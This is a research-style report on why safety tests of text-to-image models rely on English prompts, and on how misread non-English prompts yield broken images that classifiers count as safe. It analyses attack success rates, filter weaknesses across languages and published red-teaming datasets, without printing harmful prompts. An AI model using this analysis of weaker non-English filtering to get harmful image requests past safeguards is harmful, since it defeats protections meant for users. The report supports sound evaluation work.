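# English-language bias in safety tests of text-to-image models, and how training language affects attack results

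## How a text-to-image system reads a prompt and where it is checked

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's services alone produce 4 billion images a week. Some users request images that developers do not want to supply, such as gore, sexual images of real people or forged scenes of political events. Developers therefore add checks around the model, and both they and outside researchers test the whole system with prompts written to elicit forbidden images.

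Those test prompts are nearly all in English, but users can write in any language. Whether a low rate of harmful images in an English test carries over to Hindi or Romanian depends on how each part of the system handles prompts in those languages, and not all parts handle them the same way.

### From the prompt to the picture

Suppose someone types, in Hindi, a request for a boy flying a kite from a rooftop.

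In many current systems, a language model first rewrites the user's request. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) calls this component a "reasoner". It turns a short or vague request into a long description that resembles the captions on which the image model trained. Adding the rewriter raised the model's score from 0.843 to 0.930 on GenEval, a benchmark of whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. The rewriter's instructions for that benchmark call for "one coherent English paragraph". GenEval's prompts are already in English, but under the same instructions the rewriter should translate a Hindi request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that also develops a basic prompt before generating the image.

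Prompt rewriting can also change safety results. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested two commercial models on a set of harmful prompts and found safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5. According to XSafeAI, Nano Banana Pro modifies prompts to make the pictures milder, whereas Seedream either blocks a request or lets it through.

The prompt filter comes next. It is a classifier that accepts or blocks a prompt before the system makes any image, and it can be a small program trained only for that job or a language model given a policy to apply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an early check, in which a language model compares the request with the rules, and a later check, in which a separate "safety reasoning model" inspects everything that enters the image tool. In Lens, the rewriter also acts as a filter because it can reject a request.

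If the kite request passes, it goes to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the numbers that guide the image generator. The encoder splits the sentence into fragments, assigns each fragment a list of numbers, and then adjusts each list based on the others, so that the numbers for "kite" reflect that a boy is holding it. If the request is in Hindi and the encoder was trained on little Hindi, the numbers contain little information about the boy, the kite or the rooftop. The image generator cannot recover the missing information because it never receives the original sentence.

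In a diffusion model, the image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt. Lens takes 20 steps by default. The generator has also learned from text indirectly, because it was trained on captioned pictures and learned which patterns in the encoder's numbers go with which pictures.

The final check is an image classifier that examines the finished image before the system delivers it. A classifier that takes only the image as input cannot favour one prompt language over another. However, *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also lists classifiers that judge the prompt and image together, and these could favour one language because they take the prompt as input.

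Their overview includes two safety measures that developers take before anyone enters a prompt: removing unsafe content from the training data and fine-tuning the model. The Lens team used an image classifier to remove unsafe pictures from its training data. Because the classifier works on pictures, any protection it gives should hold in every language, while a prompt filter's protection may not.

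The rewriter, the filter, the encoder and the generator all learn from text, and sometimes the image checker does too. Researchers call the share of each language in that text the training language distribution. Each component has its own distribution, so a system's filter may have learned almost entirely from English while its encoder learned from dozens of languages, or the other way round.

### Three designs and the languages they understand

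The older design uses a CLIP-type encoder. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns pictures into numbers and one that does the same for captions. Training moves a picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The caption network therefore learns a language only to the extent that the training data includes captions in that language. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses one such encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses two, plus T5, an encoder trained only on text. *PaMuk-Bench* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, 2026) describes both CLIP and T5 as trained mainly on English.

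*CTA-Flux* (2025) attributes language bias to predominantly English training data and works around it by adding a separate branch to an existing model to handle Chinese prompts. Some developers instead build models for several languages from the start. *SoS* (2026) lists AltDiffusion-m9 and two Kandinsky models as multilingual, unlike Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, whose makers do not advertise them as multilingual.

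A newer design keeps the diffusion generator but replaces the encoder with a large language model. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, and *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons: the model already links words with images, it remains strong in language, and it accepts pictures as well as text, which allows editing. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a later model from the same family, partly because it handles both Chinese and English well.

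With this design, the languages a system can follow depend mostly on the text its language model was trained on, and less on the captions. The clearest case is Lens, whose roughly 800 million captions are all in English, apart from words that appear inside the pictures. The team froze the language model, so image training could not change it, yet the finished system follows prompts in Chinese and French. This is probably because the language model turns a French sentence and its English translation into similar numbers, so a generator trained only on the English ones can also use the French ones. The team tested encoders on five languages (English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish), all with plenty of text available for training. They also warn that quality and accuracy may still be lower outside English, and that a strong encoder cannot fully replace training on captions in many languages.

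In the third design, one model both reads the prompt and draws the image. This report calls it a multimodal language model, meaning a language model that also generates images. Janus Pro, for example, predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) say in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* that such models understand meaning much better than diffusion models do, including in prompts that are not in English. What such a model understands depends on the text it was trained on. How well it can draw from prompts in a given language also depends on how it was trained to connect text with pictures.

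The designs overlap, and their labels predict less than one might hope. Gheorghe and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into six languages and gave them to four models. The scores below measure how closely each picture matches the English caption, and a higher score means a closer match.

| Model | What reads the prompt | English | French | Romanian | Arabic | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
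| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 27.07 | 22.25 | 15.39 | 6.39 | 5.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | two CLIP encoders and T5 | 27.06 | 25.08 | 18.97 | 6.75 | 7.35 |
| PixArt-Sigma | T5 | 26.25 | 23.47 | 17.74 | 4.91 | 6.22 |
| Scale-RAE | Qwen, a multilingual language model | 26.57 | 23.47 | 17.61 | 12.25 | 11.36 |

The model built on Qwen does clearly better than the others in Arabic and Hindi, but it scores less than half as high in those languages as in English. In French and Romanian it does no better than Stable Diffusion 3.5. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-Sigma, the researchers spelled the Arabic and Hindi prompts in Latin letters, so those four figures combine the effects of language and spelling.

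In a follow-up experiment in the same study, the researchers retrained only the language side of Scale-RAE, on roughly 8,000 translated prompts per language, and left the image generator unchanged. The Arabic score rose to 25.17 and the Hindi score to 24.98, close to the English 26.57. The generator could therefore already draw those scenes, but it had not been receiving the Hindi and Arabic prompts in a form it could use. If the same holds for harmful scenes, and there is no obvious reason why it should not, a model that fails to produce them from Hindi prompts may start to do so after a small upgrade to its language side.

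### What the tests count

The unsafe score is the share of a prompt's images that a classifier labels unsafe. Leng and colleagues generate ten images per prompt, so three unsafe labels make a score of 0.3. They switch off all external safety mechanisms before generating the images, so the score measures the model alone and not how well a filter would have worked.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the result the attacker wanted. It depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attack works on one try in ten and every try counts separately, its rate is 0.10. If a prompt counts as a success when any of ten independent tries works, the same attack's rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate validly measures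 its own quantity. Tests across languages can easily fail the second condition, because the judge (the person, classifier or model that decides whether a prompt or image is harmful) may be better at English.

Evaluating a prompt filter requires both its true positive rate, the share of harmful prompts it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. For example, a filter that blocks every Hindi prompt has a true positive rate of 1 on Hindi prompts, but its false positive rate is also 1, so it is useless to anyone who writes in Hindi.

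### Multiplying the chances

For a harmful prompt to end in a harmful picture on someone's screen, three things have to happen in a row:

chance of an unsafe delivered image = chance the prompt passes the filter × chance the image shows what was asked × chance the image checker lets it through

The first factor is 1 minus the filter's true positive rate. The second depends on whether the model interprets the prompt correctly and whether it can generate the requested content after its developers cleaned the training data. The third is the share of harmful pictures that the checker misses.

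The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the multiplication behaves.

| Case | Passes filter | Shows what was asked | Passes image checker | Unsafe image delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Another language | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| The same language, better understood | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.405 |

In the first two rows, the other language's filter is far weaker than the English one: it stops one harmful prompt in ten, while the English filter stops six. Yet the last column alone makes the other language look twice as safe. Comprehension failure keeps its figure down. This is when the model produces a harmless or broken image because it did not understand the prompt, not because it refused. Classifiers tend to label such images safe, as Leng and colleagues found when they examined the damaged ones. In the third row, the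 developer has fitted a better encoder and left the filter and checker unchanged, and the risk has risen four and a half times, to more than double the English figure.

The formula holds only if the second factor is measured on prompts that passed the filter and the third on images that show what was asked. Measuring comprehension on all prompts and multiplying it by the filter's pass rate may give the wrong result, because the prompts that pass could well be the oddly worded ones that the encoder also handles poorly. The formula also leaves out accidents, such as a misread prompt that produces a different unsafe image.

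Outsiders can rarely measure the factors separately. With an API model, which they can reach only through its owner's service, the training data, filters and rewriting are all hidden. OpenAI's own figures show that similar rates of unsafe images can arise in different ways. In its test of one Images 2.5 model on deliberately difficult prompts, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user an unsafe image. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts, and 0.52% would have shown an unsafe image. For political content, they blocked only 9.2%, while 90.4% led to a safe image and 0.35% would have shown an unsafe one. OpenAI breaks these results down by policy category but not by language. If the model understood a language poorly, the test would count misread prompts as safe results, which would improve the system's score.

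Rewriting a prompt can change how well both the filter and the encoder handle it. If a system translates a Hindi request into English and then filters the translation, both work in their strongest language, and the result should look like the first row of the table. If it filters the Hindi and translates afterwards, the filter may be weak but the encoder still receives English, as in the third row. OpenAI describes a check on each side of the rewriting step, one on the request before it goes to the image model and another on the text the image tool receives.

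## Why safety test prompts are mostly in English

OpenAI's figures are not broken down by language. Outside researchers could supply that breakdown, but the test prompts they share are almost all in English. Bavalatti and colleagues pooled eight open datasets, 119,561 prompts in all, and ran a language-detection program that labelled 98.4% of them English.

### What the 98.4% covers

| Dataset | Prompts | Origin of the prompts |
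| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGenExplicit56k | 55,993 | captions that software wrote for explicit images |
| LatentGuardCoPro | 46,072 | a language model working from a list of unsafe concepts |
| ART | 6,571 | open prompt-sharing websites |
| I2P | 4,522 | real-world prompts |
| P4D | 4,467 | an automated search for weaknesses in safety measures |
| Adversarial Nibbler | 924 | a crowdsourced challenge |
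| MMA Diffusion | 812 | automated changes to harmful prompts |
| SneakyPrompt | 200 | automated changes to harmful prompts |

SafeGenExplicit56k and LatentGuardCoPro supply 85% of the pool. Software wrote the text in both, so their language reflects what the researchers set it to produce rather than what users type. ART, I2P and Adversarial Nibbler, the three that clearly draw on prompts from people, make up about a tenth of the pool. The pool is also narrower than its size suggests, because about 49% of the prompts concern sexual content and about a quarter ask for nothing harmful.

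The 98.4% figure for English is a share of the 114,841 prompts counted by language, which is 4,720 fewer than the pool contains. Bavalatti and colleagues do not explain the gap. Duplicates are a likely cause, because I2P and P4D are nearly the same size and score almost the same on the review's measures of variety, as they would if they shared most of their prompts. Even if all 4,720 missing prompts were in other languages, English would still account for 94.5% of the pool.

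The review gives no language counts for individual datasets, but its totals show that the labelled prompts outside the two largest datasets, taken together, are also mostly English. The detector labelled 1,837 prompts as non-English. Even if all of these and all the missing prompts came from the six smaller datasets, the labelled prompts in those six would still be about 86% English.

Some of the language labels may be wrong, because the detector is a classifier that picks the likeliest language from a fixed list and has no label for text that isn't in any language. The pool contains plenty of such text. Automated changes to harmful prompts tend to leave strings that mean nothing to a human reader, and SafeGenExplicit56k contains the non-word "araffe" almost 3,000 times, apparently because the captioning software kept producing it.

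This probably explains why Swahili is the most common label in the review after English, with 636 prompts, more than French and Italian combined. Nothing in the descriptions of the eight datasets suggests that anyone collected Swahili prompts. If all 636 are garbled or misread English, the share of other languages falls from 1.6% to about 1.0%. Some prompts labelled as English could also be gibberish. The researchers checked 1,316 of their harm labels by hand but report no such check of the language labels.

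So the decimal place means little, but the imbalance is real. The detector found two prompts in Arabic and none in Chinese.

### Models that learned from English captions

Bavalatti and colleagues do not say why the prompts are in English. One good explanation is that researchers tested the models available to them, often Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify and which was trained mainly on English captions.

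Those captions came from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion pictures with accompanying text. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web. They collected pictures with their alt text, the description a web page supplies for screen readers and search engines. A language detector then sorted the descriptions by language, with a "no language" result available when its confidence was low. The team used CLIP models to discard pairs in which the picture and text did not match well. This filtering and some simpler checks removed around 90% of the original images.

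| Part of LAION-5B | Pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.32 billion | 39.7% |
| More than 100 other languages | 2.26 billion | 38.6% |
| No clear language, often names of products or places | 1.27 billion | 21.7% |

Russian is the most common language after English, with about 240 million pairs, which is 10.6% of the multilingual part and roughly a tenth of the English total. French makes up 7.4% of the multilingual part, German and Spanish 6.6% each, and Chinese 6.3% (about 140 million pairs). More than 95 other languages make up the rest.

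Less than half of LAION-5B is in English, but Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on the English part, plus a subset of high-resolution images and a subset of attractive ones. The model's bias towards English therefore came partly from their choice of data, not only from what was available on the web. That choice was probably sensible at the time, since their CLIP encoder would have handled Russian captions poorly.

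The developers warn in the model card (their notes for users) on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1* page that the model "will not work as well in other languages" as in English. Stability AI's card for *Stable Diffusion 2.1* has the same warning.

A test of a safety measure needs prompts that the unprotected model would follow. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case. It presents a method of concept erasure, which alters a model's weights so that it no longer produces a particular kind of content. A nudity classifier flagged 34.69% of the images that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the I2P prompts. The paper's method cut this to 0.54%, while the rates for ten earlier methods ranged from 1.29% to 31.15%.

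Those differences are visible only because the original model understood the prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a closely related model, barely followed Hindi prompts in the comparison by Gheorghe and colleagues. If the same test were run in Hindi, the original model would probably produce very few of the requested images, and all eleven methods would look excellent, even though the test would mostly be measuring the model's failure to understand the prompts.

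Stable Diffusion 1.5 followed French prompts far better than Hindi ones, so a harmful French prompt would probably work fairly often. Poor comprehension is therefore a strong argument for leaving Hindi out of safety tests, but it does not justify leaving out French.

### Newer models and Chinese

The argument is also weaker than it used to be. *AltDiffusion* (2024) describes a model that works in 18 languages. Its developers fitted a multilingual encoder to an English-only diffusion model, then trained the combination further on multilingual captions from LAION-5B. Many later models handle at least Chinese and English.

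The best evidence on how well this works comes from a test of image quality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniGenBench++*, wrote 600 harmless prompts, each in English and Chinese and each in a short and a long version. They listed what every picture should contain, and a multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the pictures against the list. The scores run from 0 to 100, and 44 models have scores in all four versions. These six show the range:

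| Model | English, short | Chinese, short | English, long | Chinese, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 95.77 | 95.62 | 95.41 | 96.12 |
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 91.65 | 83.08 | 90.95 | 83.86 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 81.04 | 83.94 | 86.91 |
| Z-Image | 78.10 | 81.69 | 86.77 | 89.17 |
| Janus-Pro | 61.36 | 30.83 | 71.11 | 60.21 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 63.11 | 15.21 | 69.60 | 21.50 |

Averaged over short and long prompts, 18 of the 44 models score higher in Chinese than in English. For models like Qwen-Image or GPT-4o-1.5, testers can no longer argue that Chinese prompts would measure only how well the model understands Chinese. That argument still fully applies to UniWorld-V1. Janus-Pro falls in between, because its score halves on short Chinese prompts but drops by only about 11 points on long ones.

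A gap between languages could arise because the judge, rather than the image model, performs better in one of them. Wang and colleagues checked this with five human annotators and 1,200 judgments. On short prompts, Gemini, the judge, agreed with the human majority 88.3% of the time in English and 86.7% in Chinese. On long prompts, it agreed 85.0% of the time in English and 84.0% in Chinese. Errors of that size could obscure a gap of two or three points, but they cannot produce one as large as UniWorld-V1's.

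The benchmark covers only English and Chinese, and Chinese is a favourable case because so many of the models come from Chinese companies. A good Chinese score is no evidence about Hindi or Romanian. The results do support a check that any tester could run first, which is to measure comprehension with harmless prompts in the chosen language and include that language in the safety test if the model follows them.

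### A model that handles Chinese, tested for harm without it

Zheng and colleagues chose languages to suit the model in one part of their study but not in another. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image, which handles Chinese well.

In one experiment, researchers used 1,000 English prompts to train two models, Z-Image and Stable Diffusion 1.4, to draw a dog whenever a prompt asked for a cat. They then tested the models on prompts worded differently from the training prompts. Z-Image received 100 prompts in English and 100 in Chinese, the latter phrased as a native speaker would phrase them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 received 100 prompts, all in English, because it does not support Chinese. A vision-language model then checked the pictures for cats.

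| Version of Z-Image | Cats, familiar wording | Cats, new wording (half Chinese) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted from ESD, an older erasure method | 14% | 52% |
| DVE, another erasure method | 20% | 16% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% | 0.5% |

The original model drew a cat for every prompt, including the Chinese ones, so the later absence of cats cannot be because it failed to understand Chinese. After OPSD-Erase, cats appeared in 0.5% of the pictures. Chinese prompts made up half the test, so the rate for Chinese alone can be at most 1%. In this test, a change learned only from English prompts carried over almost completely to Chinese.

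The 52% for the older method is harder to interpret. An edit could produce about that figure by working on nearly every English prompt and failing on every Chinese one, or by failing on half the prompts in each language. Zheng and colleagues report only a combined figure for the two languages, so their results cannot distinguish a language problem from a general weakness with new wording.

They added no Chinese prompts for harmful content. They tested Z-Image on the same five prompt sets as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three of those sets are among the eight in the dataset review. For these tests, they used 2,000 training prompts for sexual content and 2,360 for a broader range of harms, all in English.

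There are two reasons to try new wording on ordinary objects. Harmful content is typically rarer in training data and may therefore be easier to remove, which would make cats the harder test. Vision-language models also recognise a cat more reliably than they recognise an unsafe picture. But a request for a cat is about as simple in Chinese as in English, whereas people can ask for sexual or violent pictures in many indirect ways, some of them specific to one language. The cat result is encouraging, but it does not show whether an English-trained edit would also stop harmful requests in Chinese.

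### Reusing prompts

If comprehension of Chinese was not the reason the harmful-content tests left it out, the reasons were probably habit and comparability. Researchers want to compare new results with older ones, and a difference like 0.54% versus 1.29% means very little unless both figures come from the same prompts. A team that switched to Chinese prompts would have to rerun every earlier method, and readers could no longer check the new figures against published ones.

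That is a good reason to keep the English prompts, but not much of a reason to leave out Chinese ones, since a second set of results in Chinese would leave the English comparison intact. Adding Chinese prompts would also have had less of a downside than usual on Z-Image, because there were few published figures to match. Many older methods were too closely tied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to transfer directly, so Zheng and colleagues had to build adapted versions for the comparison.

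New datasets that reuse existing prompts also keep their original language. The automated methods behind MMA Diffusion and SneakyPrompt alter an existing harmful prompt while trying to preserve its meaning, so if that prompt is in English, the result will be English or garbled English.

There is a better reason for prompts collected from real users to be in English. They show what people actually typed, which a translation cannot do, and people using a model that works best in English will mostly write in English. But these prompts provide little evidence of what users will type once a model handles their own language.

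Safety filters are another reason test prompts stay in English. Bavalatti and colleagues note that developers use these datasets both to train and to test safety classifiers, so a filter trained on English prompts can do well when it is also tested in English. If a filter works only in English, testers may see little point in trying it on Hindi prompts because they expect it to fail. A developer deciding whether to fix the filter would still want to know how many harmful Hindi prompts it misses.

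### Translating prompts or collecting new ones

Adding a language to a safety test takes work, and machine translation can do only part of it. *AltDiffusion* gives the example of the painter Qi Baishi, whose name a translation tool may turn into "white stone." In a safety test, the same kind of error could remove a politician's name from a request for a forged photograph. The model would then produce a harmless picture, and the tester would record a safe result.

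Someone who knows the language has to read the prompts, which costs money, but the work is manageable for a single widely spoken language. For UniGenBench++, a language model wrote the English and Chinese versions together. Three annotators then checked all 600 pairs, in both lengths, along with 4,830 requirements for the pictures. They looked at whether the prompts sounded natural in each language and whether a judge could decide each requirement from the picture alone. By majority vote, 99.1% of the requirements passed.

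Bilingual testing is becoming more common in work on image quality but is far from universal. Wang and colleagues compare their benchmark with five earlier ones, none of which supports more than one language. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 earlier benchmarks, four of them bilingual.

Liang and colleagues avoided translation. Their benchmark has 2,000 prompts in Chinese and 2,000 in English, and for the general-image half they sampled the two languages separately to reflect how each group of users writes. Portraits make up 19.7% of the Chinese prompts in that half, while no subject exceeds 11% of the English ones. They also found that English users tended to write short instructions, while Chinese users tended to write long, detailed descriptions.

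They describe this arrangement as "a natural controlled setup", which seems too generous. If a model scores worse on the Chinese prompts, the cause could be the language, the larger number of portraits or the prompts' greater length. Translated pairs avoid this problem if the translation is good, because only the language changes. They are therefore better for testing whether a model treats the same harmful request differently in two languages, while separately collected prompts better show how often people who write in Chinese will receive a harmful picture.

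## The same unsafe prompts in English and Chinese

Leng and colleagues gave seven image models the same harmful prompts in English and Chinese and compared their unsafe scores. The two diffusion models both scored zero in Chinese.

### Thirty prompts, seven models

The diffusion models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster version, Large Turbo. The other five were multimodal language models that anyone can download: Bagel from ByteDance, Janus and Janus Pro from DeepSeek, TokenFlow, and VILA-U.

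The English part of the study used 1,184 prompts, but the comparison with Chinese used only 30 of them. These began as short phrases covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, each inserted into a fixed template. Leng and colleagues expanded each result by hand into a long, detailed sentence. They translated the 30 sentences into Chinese with Google Translate, and bilingual experts corrected the output. Each model made ten images per prompt, or 300 per language.

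All outside filters were off, so the scores reflect only whether the image shows what the prompt asked for, the middle factor in the chain described earlier. OpenAI's Moderation API classified each image as safe or unsafe. The API received only the images, so the language of the prompt should not have affected its labels. In a check on 400 images, it agreed with human annotators 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 59.0% for two alternative classifiers.

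| Model | Type | Unsafe score, English | Unsafe score, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | diffusion | 0.280 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | diffusion | 0.200 | 0 |
| TokenFlow | multimodal | 0.300 | lower than Janus Pro |
| Bagel | multimodal | 0.327 to 0.613 | lower than Janus Pro |
| Janus | multimodal | 0.373 to 0.613 | 0.183 |
| VILA-U | multimodal | 0.460 to 0.613 | 0.243 |
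| Janus Pro | multimodal | 0.613 | about 0.2 |

The lower end of each of the three ranges comes from a second analysis of the English images, in which the researchers put an image checker in front of the classifier and counted anything it blocked as safe. This can only lower a score, so the unfiltered score is at least as high as the filtered one (0.327 for Bagel, for instance). The upper end is Janus Pro's 0.613, the highest English average of any model.

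Janus Pro's average for Chinese prompts appears to be 0.197. Leng and colleagues report that Janus Pro and VILA-U produced the most unsafe images from Chinese prompts, so Bagel and TokenFlow produced fewer than either.

### Broken pictures that count as safe

The two Stable Diffusion models made 84 and 60 unsafe images out of 300 each from the English prompts, and none from the Chinese versions. The models did not refuse the Chinese prompts, but according to Leng and colleagues, the resulting images were damaged or unrelated to the request, so the classifier did not label them unsafe.

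This is expected, because the model family's text encoders were trained mainly on English. The models could draw the unsafe content, since they did so when prompted in English.

The researchers counted damaged images in an English experiment, but not in the Chinese test. The experiment examined why diffusion models had lower unsafe scores in English too. The researchers picked 50 harmful prompts with complicated wording from a set of posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the offensive words. Each model made ten images per prompt, and human annotators identified the damaged ones, which showed meaningless pixels, black patches, or just text from the prompt.

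| Model | Damaged, harmless twins | Damaged, harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| Bagel | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| VILA-U | 0% | 0% |
| Janus Pro | 0% | 0% |

The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from harmful prompts as safe. (Some of the rates cannot be exact shares of 500 images, because 4.5% of 500 is 22.5. The annotators may have labelled a sample.)

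The harmless twins are the best part of this design because they isolate the effect of the offensive words. If Stable Diffusion had a built-in defence that ruined the picture whenever a prompt contained an offensive word, removing those words should have prevented most of the damage. The damage barely changed, so it came from something the harmful prompts and their twins share, probably the complicated wording.

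Image damage could explain most of the English gap for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but not for Large Turbo. This is a rough estimate based on the scores that Leng and colleagues give for all 500 message-board prompts with the image checker on. Large scored 0.027, Bagel 0.144 and Janus 0.147. If 80% of Large's images were damaged and therefore safe, the intact 20% must have scored about 0.135, nearly the same as Bagel and Janus. The same correction raises Large Turbo's score only from 0.014 to about 0.04. The true correction is probably smaller for both diffusion models, because the researchers chose the 50 prompts for their complexity and the other 450 may have caused less damage.

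Leng and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion models are weaker at understanding prompts is too broad, even for English. *Lens* compares models on OneIG, a general image benchmark with separate English and Chinese prompt sets. On the English set, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.462, well ahead of Bagel (0.361) and Janus Pro (0.267). On GenEval, the test of objects, counts and colours, Janus Pro was ahead by 0.800 to 0.710. Stable Diffusion 3.5 follows ordinary English prompts reasonably well but fails on rambling message-board English. In Chinese, it failed even on carefully corrected sentences.

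The researchers also tested another explanation, that multimodal models make a harmful prompt worse by adding details. They asked Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro to rephrase the long template prompts and measured the toxicity of both versions with another classifier. The original prompts averaged 0.368 and the rephrased ones 0.247, 0.210 and 0.117, so the models had made the prompts less toxic. This result does not support the explanation, although the way a model rephrases a prompt may not match how it processes the prompt when generating an image.

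### The models that read Chinese also scored lower

The multimodal models' unsafe scores were much lower in Chinese than in English. Leng and colleagues emphasise that the Chinese scores stayed high, but they were high only in comparison with zero. Janus Pro went from 184 unsafe images out of 300 in English to about 59 in Chinese, a drop of roughly two thirds. The scores for Janus and VILA-U fell by about half or more, and TokenFlow's fell by at least a third.

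Part of the drop is probably due to a milder comprehension failure. Janus Pro follows harmless Chinese prompts less well than English ones, but this difference is smaller than the drop in unsafe scores. It scored about 15% lower in Chinese on the long harmless prompts that Wang and colleagues tested, and about 10% lower on OneIG (0.240 against 0.267). Comprehension explains Bagel's result even less well, because Bagel did slightly better on OneIG in Chinese than in English (0.370 against 0.361), yet its unsafe score seems to have fallen by 40% or more.

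These figures may be compatible because a quality benchmark gives partial credit, while an unsafe score doesn't. Suppose a prompt asks for six things and the model draws five. A benchmark might give the picture 83%, but if the missing item is the one that would have made it unsafe, the classifier labels the picture safe and the prompt adds nothing to the unsafe score. A model that handles everyday Chinese well but doesn't know crude or explicit vocabulary would show this pattern. Such vocabulary may well be rare in captions that developers have cleaned, though the study has no evidence on that.

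Translation may also have changed more than the language. The template includes a style reference from English-language internet culture, which may mean less in a Chinese sentence. Wording alone can shift these scores considerably. With the image checker on, Janus scored 0.543 on the short English versions of the 30 prompts and 0.373 on the long ones, although both were built on the same harmful phrases. That gap of 0.17 is about as large as the smallest drop that Chinese could have caused for Janus.

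The least likely explanation seems to be that the models had learned to be careful in Chinese. Nothing in the study suggests this, but its design can't rule it out because the researchers wrote harmless counterparts only for English prompts. Translating those 50 counterparts into Chinese and counting the damaged or irrelevant pictures would have resolved much of the uncertainty.

The ranking of the models is also less certain than it looks. In Chinese, Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U scored too close together for 30 prompts to separate them. In English, the ranking depends on the classifier. When Leng and colleagues scored the long template prompts with their second-best classifier, Janus got 0.313, below both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.383) and Large Turbo (0.337), while the other four multimodal models stayed above both. FLUX.1-schnell, another diffusion model they tested with that classifier,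 also scored higher than Janus on the same prompts, at 0.350.

This problem doesn't affect the zeros, because nearly any classifier would rate damaged or irrelevant pictures as harmless. The contrast with 55 unsafe images from Janus and 73 from VILA-U is also far too large to be due to chance. Unlike those two models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 apparently can't turn a harmful Chinese sentence into a harmful picture.

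Leng and colleagues' experiment only partly supports their argument that multilingual ability gives attackers more to work with. With no filters running, every model was more likely to produce an unsafe image from the English prompts, so an attacker who writes English would have gained nothing by translating them into Chinese. Translation would help such an attacker only if some filter worked less well in Chinese than in English, which the experiment did not test. Multilingual ability does increase the risk in a simpler way, because people who write in Chinese can get harmful images from VILA-U that they could not get from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

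### Safety-by-failure

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, use the term "safety-by-failure" for a low unsafe score that results from a model not understanding the prompt. They tested models that take a picture and a question and answer in text, so their numbers can't be applied to image generators. But unlike Leng and colleagues, they measured how often the models refused.

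The researchers translated a benchmark of harmful requests into 11 languages and had native or proficient speakers check the translations. In one part of the test, they paired each text request with a plain black image. A language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, judged the answers. Of the three models tested, PALO and PARROT had learned most of their multilingual image skills in a late stage of training, from instructions in several languages, while Qwen3-VL had received multilingual material throughout.

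PALO and PARROT gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of requests in languages they handled well, such as English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate dropped to 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. It also refused few requests in those two languages, so refusals don't explain the drop. Many of the answers described things that weren't in the picture, repeated filler text or went off topic, and the judge marked them safe.

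Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern, with the fewest unsafe answers in English (3%) and the most in Bengali (16%) and Hindi (13%). Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen3-VL could process requests in all these languages and that its safety training worked best in English. If so, Bengali appeared to be one of PALO's safest languages only because PALO processed Bengali very poorly.

That explanation of PALO's results is convincing. The contrast with Qwen3-VL is harder to attribute to a single cause, because Qwen3-VL is also newer and built on a different language model. Its safety record is also worse when the harmful request appears as text inside the image. In those tests, its unsafe rate ranged from 5% to 16% across language combinations, and its refusal rate from 4% to 21%. At least 63% of its answers in each combination were therefore neither unsafe nor refusals. Some of these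 could be sensible, harmless replies, while others could be the same kind of misreading that made PALO look safe.

Qwen3-VL understood more languages than PALO but gave fewer unsafe answers overall, with rates of 3% to 16% against PALO's 4% to 33%, so better understanding doesn't always make a model more dangerous. A model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it for the right reason. The multimodal models in the Chinese image test understood the requests, but with their external filters off, they had little to make them refuse.

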